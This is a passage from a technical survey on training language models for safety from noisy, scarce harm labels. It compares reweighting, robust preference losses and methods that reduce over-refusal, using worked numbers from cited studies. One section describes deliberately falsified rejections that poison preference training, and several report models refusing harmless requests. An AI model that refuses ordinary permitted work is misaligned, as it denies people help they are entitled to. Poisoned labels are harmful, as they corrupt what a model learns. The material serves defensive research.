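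Any other cost ratio requires an estimate of the false-flag rate. In *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, Liu and Tao (2014) proved that the noise rate can't exceed the probability of the noisy label. If reviewers flag 0.1% of answers about cooking, the false-flag rate is at most 0.1%, and it is exactly 0.1% if those answers are never harmful. This limit is easy to apply when 99% of answers are harmless, because some kinds of answer will almost certainly contain no harm.

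The correction multiplies the main term of Natarajan and colleagues' error bound by 5.7 at the example's error rates, so keeping that term the same size takes about 32 times as many examples. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 70% miss rate.

These formulas assume that reviewers are equally likely to misjudge any harmless answer. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, drop that assumption when training a reward model on single likes and dislikes. They use the same corrected loss but estimate both error rates separately for each answer. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers to nurses' questions and still miss 70% of harmful ones, a flagged answer to one of these questions has a weight of 3.8 under the label "harmful" and −2.8 under "harmless", close to the earlier values. But each unflagged answer now has a weight of −0.2 under "harmful", 60 times as large as with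 a false-flag rate of 0.1%. For every 100 harmless answers, the five wrong flags add 19 to the total weight under "harmful", and the 95 unflagged answers subtract 19.

The log alone generally can't determine these rates, so Pan and colleagues also use a small set of answers with verified labels. A network predicts the two error rates for each answer, and the method uses them to convert the observed label into an estimate of the true one. It then adjusts the network to minimise the optimal-transport distance between the answers with estimated labels and the verified set. This distance depends partly on the text, so the method compares a medical answer mainly with verified medical answers. CleanRM beat earlier methods of handling noise. When harm is rare, however, choosing the verified set at random would be wasteful, because 1,000 answers would include only about ten harmful ones.

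### Flipped preference pairs

In preference pairs, the usual error is a flip, where the label marks the worse answer as the better one. Every pair contains one preferred and one rejected answer, so rarity doesn't amplify the error, and a flip rate of 1% makes 1% of the rejections wrong. Rarity does amplify the error if a developer builds the pairs from flags. Pairing each of the 400 flagged answers with a refusal produces 100 pairs that train the model to prefer a refusal to a good answer, a flip rate of 25%.

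Practitioners often use label smoothing, which treats each label as correct only with probability $1-\varepsilon$, where ε is the flip rate. If $L$ is the DPO loss on the pair as labelled and $L'$ the loss with the two answers swapped, the smoothed loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L+\varepsilon\,L'.$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this doesn't recover the loss on clean data. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the second term instead of adding it:

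$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L-\varepsilon\,L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

This loss uses Natarajan and colleagues' correction with equal error rates in both directions. If labels flip at random, its average equals the DPO loss on correctly labelled pairs.

The two methods have opposite effects on an individual pair. The table shows how strongly each pushes the model towards the labelled preference when ε is 0.1. The first column is the label's probability under the model's implied rewards.

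| Model's agreement with the label | DPO | Label smoothing | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 0.010 | −0.090 | 0.135 |

Label smoothing stops pushing the model toward a label once the model gives that label a 90% probability, and pulls it back if the probability goes higher. Robust DPO always adds 0.125 to DPO's push. On correctly labelled pairs, this addition offsets the wrong-way push from flipped pairs. On flipped pairs, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge, it moves the model in the wrong direction faster than DPO does. Robust DPO relies on correct pairs outnumbering flipped ones among examples that the model treats alike.

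Pairs made from flags don't meet that condition. The 100 pairs built from harmless answers are all mislabelled, while the 300 built from harmful answers are all correct. A model that can distinguish the two groups will learn a separate preference from each, and robust DPO will strengthen the wrong preference as well as the right one.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews on 10,000 pairs, after flipping the preference labels on a random 40% of them. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for label smoothing. DPO on unflipped data also scored 0.99. Label smoothing did help when they trained a separate reward model first, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, but the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

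They also used Anthropic's helpful-harmless data without adding any flips, and set ε to 0.1. DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 46% compared with the model before preference training, label smoothing by 39% and robust DPO by 51%. Their theory predicts that robust DPO needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. This is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

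### What happens when researchers add wrong labels

Several recent experiments flip a known share of labels and measure how much performance drops. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping the labels on 20% of training pairs reduced DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat quality, by 8.7%. The result fell by 2.9% for the proposed method, which scores the risk of individual words, and by between 4% and 6% for two other methods.

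*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) tested safety training with up to 40% of labels flipped. DPO's performance dropped markedly. Methods that correct or reweight the data held up better but still lost much of their performance at high flip rates. The most robust method used an outside reward model that was not trained on the flipped labels. A developer can read this as evidence for checking labels against a separate source, which can provide information that reweighting the original labels cannot.

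Those flips were random, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a flip depend on features of the example, such as length. DPO was again among the most sensitive methods, while label smoothing and robust DPO were moderately resilient. A method that learned to predict each pair's flip probability did best, and its predictions closely matched the true probabilities. However, the researchers designed the pattern of flips, and real reviewers' mistakes may follow one that is harder to learn.

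*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for safety. It trained reward models on ratings with random errors and tested whether they scored the better of two answers higher. Accuracy on the safety questions was 90% without added noise, and it stayed between 74% and 90% in every condition except when the labels were completely random. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal than other preferences. Random errors also don't favour either answer, so a model that can't memorise them still learns from the correct majority. None of these experiments reproduces the case where harmless answers outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1 and wrong flags can outnumber right ones.

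### Does KTO ignore wrong flags?

Ethayarajh and colleagues give two theoretical reasons why KTO should tolerate noise. The first is that examples with extreme implied rewards stop contributing to training. A rejected answer that has become much more likely during training may be mislabelled, and KTO's updates from it shrink toward zero.

With β at 0.1, the push falls to 2.7% of its maximum when the answer's log ratio is 50 above the reference point. For a 300-word answer, that takes only an 18% increase in the probability of each word.

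This mechanism can treat a wrongly flagged answer and a serious harm the same way. A correct answer to a nurse's question becomes more likely because it resembles many accepted answers. A dangerous answer also becomes more likely if it resembles some of the 700 missed harms that the developer treats as acceptances. Both are rejected answers with a high log ratio, so KTO pushes them down less. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the method may ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. They suggest a lower β and more epochs, but these would also make the model learn more from wrong flags.

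A large weight on rejections removes much of the protection. At a weight of 166, the lowest KTO's rule allows in the running example, a rejection with only 2.7% of the maximum push still counts more than four times as much as an acceptance with the full push. KTO also doesn't discount any of the wrong flags at the start of training, when all log ratios are zero.

The second result concerns reviewers who disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B. Even the best possible DPO model will give B more often than A if the reference model favours B strongly enough (by more than 58 to 1 when β is 0.1). Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B if acceptances and rejections are weighted equally and A and B are the only possible answers.

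When rejections are scarce, they need more weight than approvals, and the guarantee no longer holds. With a weight of 166 on rejections and 1 on approvals, KTO pushes A down once rejections make up more than 0.6% of A's labels. In the example with a 60% majority, training pushes both answers down, A with a force of 0.4 × 166 − 0.6 = 65.8 and B with a force of 0.6 × 166 − 0.4 = 99.2.

If the two answers are equally likely, B falls faster, as it should. But suppose the model gives B 80% of the time and A 20%, with both at the reference point. Pushing either answer down helps the other in proportion to the other's share. The push towards B is then 65.8 × 0.8, or about 53, and the push towards A is 99.2 × 0.2, or about 20, so the update makes B, the minority's choice, more likely. The guarantee therefore fails when the model already leans towards the wrong answer, which is when a developer would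 want it.

### Labels that answer a different question

Some labels are wrong for training because they record something other than harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers in two widely used preference datasets. It rated 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF as safe.

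The reviewers may have labelled the answers correctly in both cases. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of the two, and it can still be harmful. In HH-RLHF, a rejected answer may just be less helpful. Either label can work in a method that compares the two answers. But if a developer splits the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs into acceptances and rejections for KTO, most of the answers marked as good would be harmful, assuming the judge is right. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call this way of splitting pairs naive.

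Reviewers also disagree when they answer the same question. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a second round of annotation on 400 items from Anthropic's data. The number of harmful answers barely changed, with 162 in one round and 170 in the other. But the labels matched on only about 70% of the items, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such labels can give a good estimate of the harm rate even though many individual rejections are in doubt.

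Agreement between annotators varies a lot with the task. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), annotators of Llama 2's answers disagreed on only 6% of labels. Some of these disagreements came from confusing similar categories, such as a refusal and a harmful refusal, and others were differences of opinion. For example, an annotator with an East Asian background objected to a sentence in which a man named Tanaka is too busy as a ninja to travel, while a North African annotator saw nothing wrong with it.

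*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the model cheerfully agrees. Of 104 American raters, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The gap is large, though each group had only about 25 members.

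*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings of toxic content by members of the targeted group with ratings by outsiders, and found significant differences. It calls harm that only group members recognise "missed harm", and content that only outsiders find harmful "amplified harm". If the developer treats the group's judgement as correct, missed harm counts as a miss and amplified harm as a false flag, and the rates of both depend on who reviews the answers. The developer has to choose whose judgement to treat as correct, because noise correction can't determine that.

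Averaging the votes doesn't solve the problem either, because a vote share measures how divided people are, not uncertainty about a fact. Among raters with an opinion, 64% considered the conversation about the lynching tree unsafe. If that share were treated as the probability of harm, the model would refuse at any cost ratio above about 0.6. At a cost ratio of 50, two objections from 100 raters would be enough to justify a refusal.

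### Deliberately false rejections

An attacker can choose which labels to falsify. If a developer weights each rejection 166 times as heavily as an approval and a subject has 5,000 answers in the log, 30 false thumbs-down ratings are enough to outweigh all the approvals. Random errors at the same overall rate would spread over every subject and do much less damage.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes two defences for DPO. One removes a fixed number of the pairs that most affect training, and the other keeps every pair but smoothly reduces the weight of the most influential ones. Both limit the effect of a few falsified labels. But when rejections are scarce, the most influential examples may include the only correct rejections of a serious kind of harm, so a developer should have people read those examples before discarding them.

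### Relabelling or down-weighting

Wrong flags do more damage when flags are rare, but they also take less work to check, since a reviewer has to reread only 400 flagged answers rather than the 99,600 unflagged ones. Suppose a second reviewer correctly judges 90% of harmful answers and 90% of harmless ones, and makes mistakes independently of the first reviewer. Rereading the flagged answers keeps 270 of the 300 correct flags and only 10 of the 100 wrong ones, which reduces the share of wrong flags from 25% to under 4%. The appropriate weight for each remaining flag then rises from 145 to about 184. Having the same reviewer label the whole log would not help, because a 10% error rate would produce 9,900 wrong flags.

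Reviewers' independence matters more than their number. A second reviewer with the same background and instructions may repeat the first one's mistake, especially when the dispute is about what counts as harmful.

Dropping doubtful examples takes less work than relabelling them, but it can remove the harmful examples a developer most needs. *DisaBench* (2026) collected judgements of whether answers about disability were harmful. Annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 cases, with an average kappa of 0.31. A fifth rater decided the disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%. Going by that rater's decisions, discarding every disputed case would have removed 46% of the harmful answers but only 21% of the safe ones. Giving disputed cases half weight would reduce the weight of harmful answers by 23%, which is also a larger reduction than for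 safe ones.

Automatic filters face the same trade-off. *SAFER* (2025) scored preference pairs using safety-related features inside a reward model, and removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the model's safety results. *SafeLens* (2026) used estimates of each example's influence to clean a collection of labelled videos. It found a video with unverified medical claims marked as safe and another with no sexual content marked as sexual, but the paper acknowledges that the filter may also remove correct labels. Losing some correct labels matters little in a large collection, but when there are only 300 correct rejections, losing a tenth of them may remove every example of some harm.

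A filter that correctly separates safe from unsafe records may still leave errors in the finer labels. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' behaviour, five reviewers checked every record after automatic filtering. They changed only five verdicts, four of them from unsafe to safe, but made 165 corrections to the finer labels on 129 unsafe records, including 34 to the type of real-world harm. Those 165 errors would not affect the weights if every rejection had the same one, but a developer who weights dangerous medical advice more heavily than insults would give some examples the wrong weight.

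Relabelling is easier if the developer knows how each label was derived. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model record specific attributes of each prompt and answer, then used fixed rules to convert those attributes into preference labels. If a rule proves wrong, the developer can change it and recompute every label without running the model again. The labels can be reproduced from the records, but the recorded attributes may be wrong, so someone still has to check them against the prompts and answers.

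## When rejections and acceptances come from different prompts

In the running example, chemistry and medicine account for 60% of the flagged answers but only 5% of the unflagged ones. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning which subjects are flagged often, without learning what was wrong with the flagged answers.

### Learning the topic instead of the fault

Suppose the developer treats the unflagged answers as acceptances and balances the classes, so that each rejection has a weight of 249.

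| Subject | Weight of rejections | Weight of acceptances | Rejections' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and medicine | 240 × 249 = 59,760 | 4,980 | 92% |
| Everything else | 160 × 249 = 39,840 | 94,620 | 30% |

A model given only the subject would predict rejection with 92% probability for any answer about chemistry or medicine. The weight strengthens an association that already exists, raising the probability of rejection on these subjects far past 50%.

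In a language model, the shortcut works through wording that good and bad answers share. Both kinds of answer about medicines contain drug names, units and warnings, so training that makes bad answers less likely can also make good ones less likely and favour refusals, which contain little of that wording. Paired preferences rule out this shortcut because both answers in a pair have the same prompt.

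A developer can check for the problem by training a classifier to predict the flags from the prompts alone. If the classifier does well on new prompts, the language model could use the same clues in the prompts. Some of those clues may be legitimate, since certain requests do lead to more harmful answers.

### Weights that match the prompts

Covariate shift means that the inputs differ between training and use while the right output for each input stays the same. The standard correction multiplies each training example's loss by a density ratio, which is how common the input is in use divided by how common it is in training. If these frequencies are $p_{\text{use}}$ and $p_{\text{train}}$, then

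$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)=\sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,\ell(x),$$

so the weighted training loss equals the loss in use.

The same ratio can make the rejected prompts resemble the accepted ones. Let $p_+(x)$ be the share of acceptances with prompts of kind $x$, and $p_-(x)$ the share of rejections. Each rejection gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_+(x)}{p_-(x)}.$$

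Each rejection on chemistry and medicine gets a weight of 0.05/0.6, or 0.083, and every other rejection gets 0.95/0.4, or 2.375. The 240 rejections on chemistry and medicine then count as 20, and the other 160 count as 380, so chemistry and medicine make up 5% of the rejection weight, the same share as in the acceptances. If the developer also balances the classes, rejections and acceptances have equal total weight within each subject, and the subject no longer predicts the label.

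The correction assumes that the rejected answers to each kind of prompt are typical of the bad answers to it. It also requires the same kinds of prompt to occur among both the rejections and the acceptances. If a kind of prompt has no accepted answers, as would be the case for requests for nerve agent recipes, its weight is zero and training ignores its rejections. The ratio is infinite for a kind of prompt that occurs only among the acceptances, but there is no rejection to apply it to.

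Weighted averages also become noisy when the rejections and acceptances overlap only thinly. If a subject made up 5% of the acceptances but had only one of the 400 rejections, that rejection would get a weight of 20 and make up 5% of the total rejection weight. Even with the milder weights in the running example, averaging the weighted rejections is about as noisy as averaging 177 equally weighted examples.

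Describing the prompts in more detail reduces the overlap between those with rejections and those with acceptances. If flagged prompts come from paid testers, a classifier given their full text may recognise nearly all of them, and the estimated weights would be close to zero. A coarser description, such as the subject, avoids this but leaves other differences uncorrected.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

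Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat training on single labels as a classification problem. Their method, BCO, uses the implied reward as a classifier's logit and trains it to be high for acceptances and low for rejections. With $r_w$ for the implied reward of an accepted answer and $r_l$ for that of a rejected one, the loss is

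$$-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)=\log\big(1+e^{r_l-r_w}+e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}\big).$$

The DPO loss on the same two answers is $\log(1+e^{r_l-r_w})$. The BCO loss has two extra positive terms inside the logarithm, so it is always higher, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss.

Subtracting a constant δ from both rewards doesn't change the DPO loss, but it can bring the BCO loss, which is an upper bound, closer to it. The gap is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. If $r_w$ is 2 and $r_l$ is 1, the DPO loss is 0.31 and the BCO loss is 1.44, but setting δ to 1.5 lowers the BCO loss to 0.95. Jung and colleagues call this a reward shift. They set δ to the midpoint between the average implied rewards of acceptances and rejections, and update it with a moving average during training.

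KTO also has a reference point, but sets it to zero whenever the estimate is negative. Jung and colleagues argue that this hinders the model, because the average implied reward must fall below zero as the model moves away from the reference model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO, the reference point soon dropped to zero.

The two methods also treat surprising examples differently. If a rejected answer's implied reward is 5 above the reference point, KTO pushes it down with 2.7% of its maximum strength and BCO with 99%. BCO's stronger push helps if the answer is a serious harm that the model has failed to unlearn. If the answer was rejected by mistake, BCO lacks the protection that KTO sometimes provides.

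The comparison with DPO assumes that both answers have the same prompt. When they don't, BCO's loss is an upper bound on a loss that compares answers from unrelated prompts, and the part of the reward that depends on the prompt no longer cancels out. The reward shift δ can't correct this because it is the same for every subject. The first version of the paper, from April 2024, therefore multiplied each rejection's loss by a density ratio, estimated with a classifier that distinguishes the prompts of accepted answers from those of rejected ones.

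### What the BCO experiments show about different prompts

The first version also tested BCO on acceptances and rejections that shared only some of their prompts. But its text and table give different pairs of win rates for one ablation. In 2025, Jung and colleagues published a revised version that keeps the reward shift but omits the prompt-matching weight and those tests. The improvements reported for the weight are therefore weak evidence that it helps.

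The revised version trains models on 7,221 prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset with two answers to each prompt, each scored for helpfulness. Answers with the top score of 4 became acceptances and all others became rejections. The table shows results on two tests of general chat quality, where higher is better.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
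|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

BCO did best in three of the four columns, although the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points. The comparison with KTO may also be unfair. Rejections made up 61% of the data, and the paper reports giving them a weight of 1.58 in KTO. Unless 1.58 was actually the weight on acceptances and the paper misprinted it, rejections had 2.5 times the total weight of acceptances, well outside the range that KTO's designers recommend.

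These experiments hardly test what happens when rejections and acceptances come from different prompts. Acceptances were 39% of the answers, and no prompt had two of them because the researchers left out pairs with equal scores. About 77% of the prompts therefore had one acceptance and one rejection, and the rest had two rejections. In the running example, by contrast, a rejected answer usually comes from a prompt with no accepted answer.

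### A missing factor of 249

The density-ratio formula in the first version of BCO assumes equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Suppose a classifier gives a prompt a probability $g(x)$ of coming from the acceptances. With $n_+$ acceptances and $n_-$ rejections, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}=\frac{n_+\,p_+(x)}{n_-\,p_-(x)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_-}{n_+}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

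The formula without $n_-/n_+$ is right only when there are as many rejections as acceptances. With 400 rejections and 99,600 acceptances, the missing factor is 1/249. The classifier's odds are 20.75 for chemistry and medicine and 591 for everything else, and dividing them by 249 gives the correct weights of 0.083 and 2.375.

How much the omission matters depends on how training averages the loss. Per-class averaging adds the mean loss over the acceptances to the mean loss over the rejections. Pooled averaging takes a single mean over all 100,000 examples. The table shows the total weight of the rejections relative to that of the acceptances.

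| | With the factor | Without the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Per-class averaging | 1 to 1 | 249 to 1 |
| Pooled averaging | 1 to 249 | 1 to 1 |

Leaving out the factor makes the acceptances almost irrelevant under per-class averaging. Under pooled averaging, the omission happens to balance the classes, while the correct formula gives the rejections 0.4% of the total weight, so a developer who uses it has to add a separate weight for the rejections. Training the classifier on equal numbers of accepted and rejected prompts also avoids the error, because the classifier's odds then equal the density ratio.

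### Matching discounts the most dangerous subjects

Prompt matching reduces the weight on chemistry and medicine rejections by a factor of 12. With balanced classes, each of these rejections counts as much as 20.75 acceptances, and each rejection on another subject counts as much as 591. For a cost ratio of 50 and the reviewers' error rates in the running example, the appropriate weight for every flag was 145. A flag on a dangerous dose would therefore get about a seventh of the appropriate weight, and a flag on an insult would get about four times the appropriate weight.

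Whether any discount is justified depends on why these subjects have so many flags. Suppose first that reviewers catch 30% of harmful answers on every subject, and that chemistry and medicine account for 60% of the correct flags. Chemistry and medicine then have 600 harmful answers, which is 11.5% of the answers on those subjects, compared with 0.4% on other subjects. In this case, the subject is real evidence of danger, and matching removes that evidence.

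Now suppose that reviewers check chemistry and medicine more closely and catch 60% of the harm there. The 180 correct flags on those subjects then come from 300 harmful answers, while the 120 flags on other subjects come from 700, a catch rate of only 17%. A flag on another subject should therefore get 3.5 times the weight of one on chemistry or medicine. Prompt matching gives it 28 times the weight, which discounts dangerous subjects too heavily even when uneven flagging explains part of the pattern.

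The developer could instead weight the acceptances to match the subject mix of the rejections. An acceptance on chemistry or medicine would get a weight of 0.6/0.05, or 12, and any other acceptance a weight of 0.42. This would also stop the subject from predicting the label, and most of the training weight would fall on the subjects with the most flags. There are enough acceptances to tolerate the extra noise, since after weighting they are still equivalent to about 13,500 equally weighted examples.

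But within chemistry and medicine, a rejection would still count as much as 20.75 acceptances (249 divided by 12), because any weighting that balances the 240 rejections against the 4,980 acceptances must produce that ratio. With these data, weights can therefore remove the subject as a clue or keep the developer's chosen weight ratio on every subject, but not both.

### Harmless wording as a refusal trigger

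Refusal demonstrations cause a similar problem, because harmful prompts contain a lot of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from that wording. They used GPT-4o to remove the harm from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest, so a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request to retrieve documents from the cabinet legally. They call what remains a refusal trigger.

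They then trained a version of Llama 3 that other developers had modified to refuse very little. One run used only refusals. Another also used helpful examples, weighting refusals by 0.2 in the loss and helpful examples by 0.8. The table shows how often the model refused the triggers and reworded versions that resembled them less and less.

| Test prompts | Before training | Refusals alone | Refusals and helpful examples |
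|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Trained on refusals alone, the model refused nearly everything. In the mixed run, refusals fell as the prompts became less like the harmful ones, which supports the idea that the model had learned to refuse the harmless wording. A separate test with Llama 2 found the same pattern in the model's internal representations, where the ordinary questions it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered.

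To remedy this, Xue and colleagues use the triggers themselves as helpful training examples. They compared 248 of these matched prompts with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. The table's first three rows show harmless prompts that the model refused, and the last row shows harmful prompts that it didn't refuse.

| Test | Before training | General examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
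| Koala, everyday questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| OR-Bench-Hard, dangerous-sounding questions | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| SORRY-Bench, harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal but let more harmful requests through. If Koala represented the harmless traffic in the running example and SORRY-Bench the harmful traffic, the matched examples would prevent about 35,700 wrongful refusals and add 66 harmful answers, which would be worthwhile at any cost ratio below about 540. Over-refusal still rose well above its starting level. The paper says that the method brings it below that level, but this happened in only two of 20 comparisons across all models and training methods.

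Oddly, the model refuses almost all school maths problems despite training on 22,000 helpful examples. If each trigger came from one harmful prompt, there were only about 250 refusals. The paper's formula sums the loss over all examples, which would give those refusals under 1% of the weight at a coefficient of 0.2. If training instead averaged the two sets separately, the refusals would get 20% of the weight, and each would count as much as 22 general examples. That would explain the extreme over-refusal. It would also mean that training showed the model each matched example far more often than each general one, or gave it far more weight.

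Another test suggests that similarity, more than repetition, reduced over-refusal. Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with the versions that had lost details. Allowing GPT-4o to drop a single detail raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6%, nearly as high as with the general examples. Dropping several raised them to 60.3%. Harmful requests got through in about 4% of cases instead of 8%. Matched prompts apparently have to stay very close to the harmful ones to prevent over-refusal.

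The method also worked less well with reinforcement learning. It reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. All these figures come from searching the answers for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so a confused or evasive answer to a harmful prompt counts as a successful attack.

### Separating the two kinds of prompt inside the model

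In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain over-refusal through the gradients of the model's outputs. A training step that makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful prompt also changes how likely it is to refuse other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are to the harmful prompt's. If a nurse's question has a gradient similarity of 0.8 to a request for a poison, a step that raises the log-probability of refusing the poison request by 1 raises the log-probability of refusing the nurse's question by about 0.8.

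They measured this similarity on 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and 25 ordinary prompts. The first two groups were highly similar and remained so throughout safety training. The effect also reached ordinary prompts. The probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% during training.

The remedy adds a stage called contrastive refinement before safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes from XSTest. The model's earlier layers learn to represent prompts of the same kind similarly and prompts of different kinds differently, with the most weight on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart. The later layers stay frozen. The model then goes through ordinary safety training on 20,000 general instructions and 1,000 refusals. A comparison version skips contrastive refinement and adds the 250 look-alikes to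 the safety training data instead.

| Model | Training | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| | Look-alikes added | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34% | 80% | 95% |
| | Look-alikes added | 53% | 83% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 71% | 91% | 94% |
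| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59% | 85% | 93% |
| | Look-alikes added | 59% | 85% | 91% |
| | Contrastive refinement | 85% | 90% | 91% |

OR-Bench and PHTest contain harmless prompts that sound harmful, and neither was used in training. Contrastive refinement made every model answer more of these prompts, with at most a small loss of safety. However, it lowered Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to general instructions, it chose those from ordinary safety training slightly more often for both larger models.

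Simply adding the look-alikes helped much less than Xue and colleagues' matched prompts did. One likely reason is that the look-alikes came from XSTest and were unrelated to the harmful prompts in the training data, whereas Xue and colleagues made their matched prompts by editing the harmful ones. The look-alikes also made up only about 1% of the mix, with four refusals for each one.

### Reducing the weight of harmful examples near the boundary

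*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Safety Representation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the weight of each harmful example according to how much it overlaps with harmless ones. The researchers first trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The classifiers distinguished the two groups well but couldn't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused.

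Their method, MOSR, averages the representations of 1,000 over-refusal prompts from OR-Bench into a single vector $H$. If $h_i$ is the representation of harmful example $i$ in a batch, the example's weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{-\cos(h_i,H)/T}}{\sum_j e^{-\cos(h_j,H)/T}},$$

where cos is the cosine similarity and $T$ controls how unequal the weights are. For two examples with similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, a $T$ of 0.5 gives weights of 0.23 and 0.77. These weights multiply a loss that pushes the model's representation of harmful text away from the original one. MOSR also puts the start of a harmful answer before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse after seeing more evidence of harm than the prompt alone provides.

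Zhang and colleagues tested the method against several others. The attack success rate below is an average over attacks with and without access to the model's internals. The over-refusal rate is an average over three sets of dangerous-sounding prompts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, attack success | Llama 3 8B, over-refusal | Mistral 7B, attack success | Mistral 7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.0% | 45.3% | 46.5% | 19.9% |
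| DPO | 5.7% | 57.6% | 20.4% | 17.6% |
| NPO | 1.7% | 67.4% | 1.6% | 71.1% |
| MOSR | 8.2% | 26.3% | 8.3% | 28.8% |

On Llama, MOSR reduced both kinds of error compared with the original model. One of the three over-refusal test sets comes from OR-Bench, which also supplied the over-refusal prompts for the weights, but over-refusal fell by a similar proportion on the other two. On Mistral, MOSR made attacks much less successful but increased over-refusal.

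The paper ranks methods by the plain average of the two rates, which puts MOSR narrowly ahead of DPO on Mistral (18.6 against 19.0). A developer who weights the two errors differently could get a different ranking. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, that 2% of the harmless ones resemble the over-refusal tests, and that the model answers all the other harmless ones. If answering a harmful request counts as much as refusing 50 harmless ones, the weighted error total on Mistral would be about 4,700 for MOSR, 10,500 for DPO, and 2,200 for NPO, which refuses most dangerous-sounding requests. If a tenth of harmless requests resembled the tests, MOSR would have a lower total than NPO.

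The formula also reduces the total weight on harmful examples, because the weights add up to one within each batch and the loss then divides by the number of examples again. In a batch of four, the average weight is a quarter of what it would be without the method. If the code follows the formula, some of the reduction in over-refusal could come from weighting harmful examples less overall. A fair test would compare MOSR with a uniform weight of one quarter.

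### Should a developer reweight or collect matched examples?

The two weighting methods in this section can adjust the weights of similar examples in opposite directions. When the prompts are described in detail, a density ratio raises the weight of rejections whose prompts resemble accepted ones and relies on nearby acceptances to counter the stronger push. MOSR lowers the weight of harmful examples that resemble harmless prompts. It uses the wrongly refused prompts only to compute weights and gives the model no good answers to them, so it limits the damage by pushing less hard. Near the boundary, however, a weaker push may also leave more harmful answers in place, such as a fluent answer with one wrong dose, which MOSR would discount.

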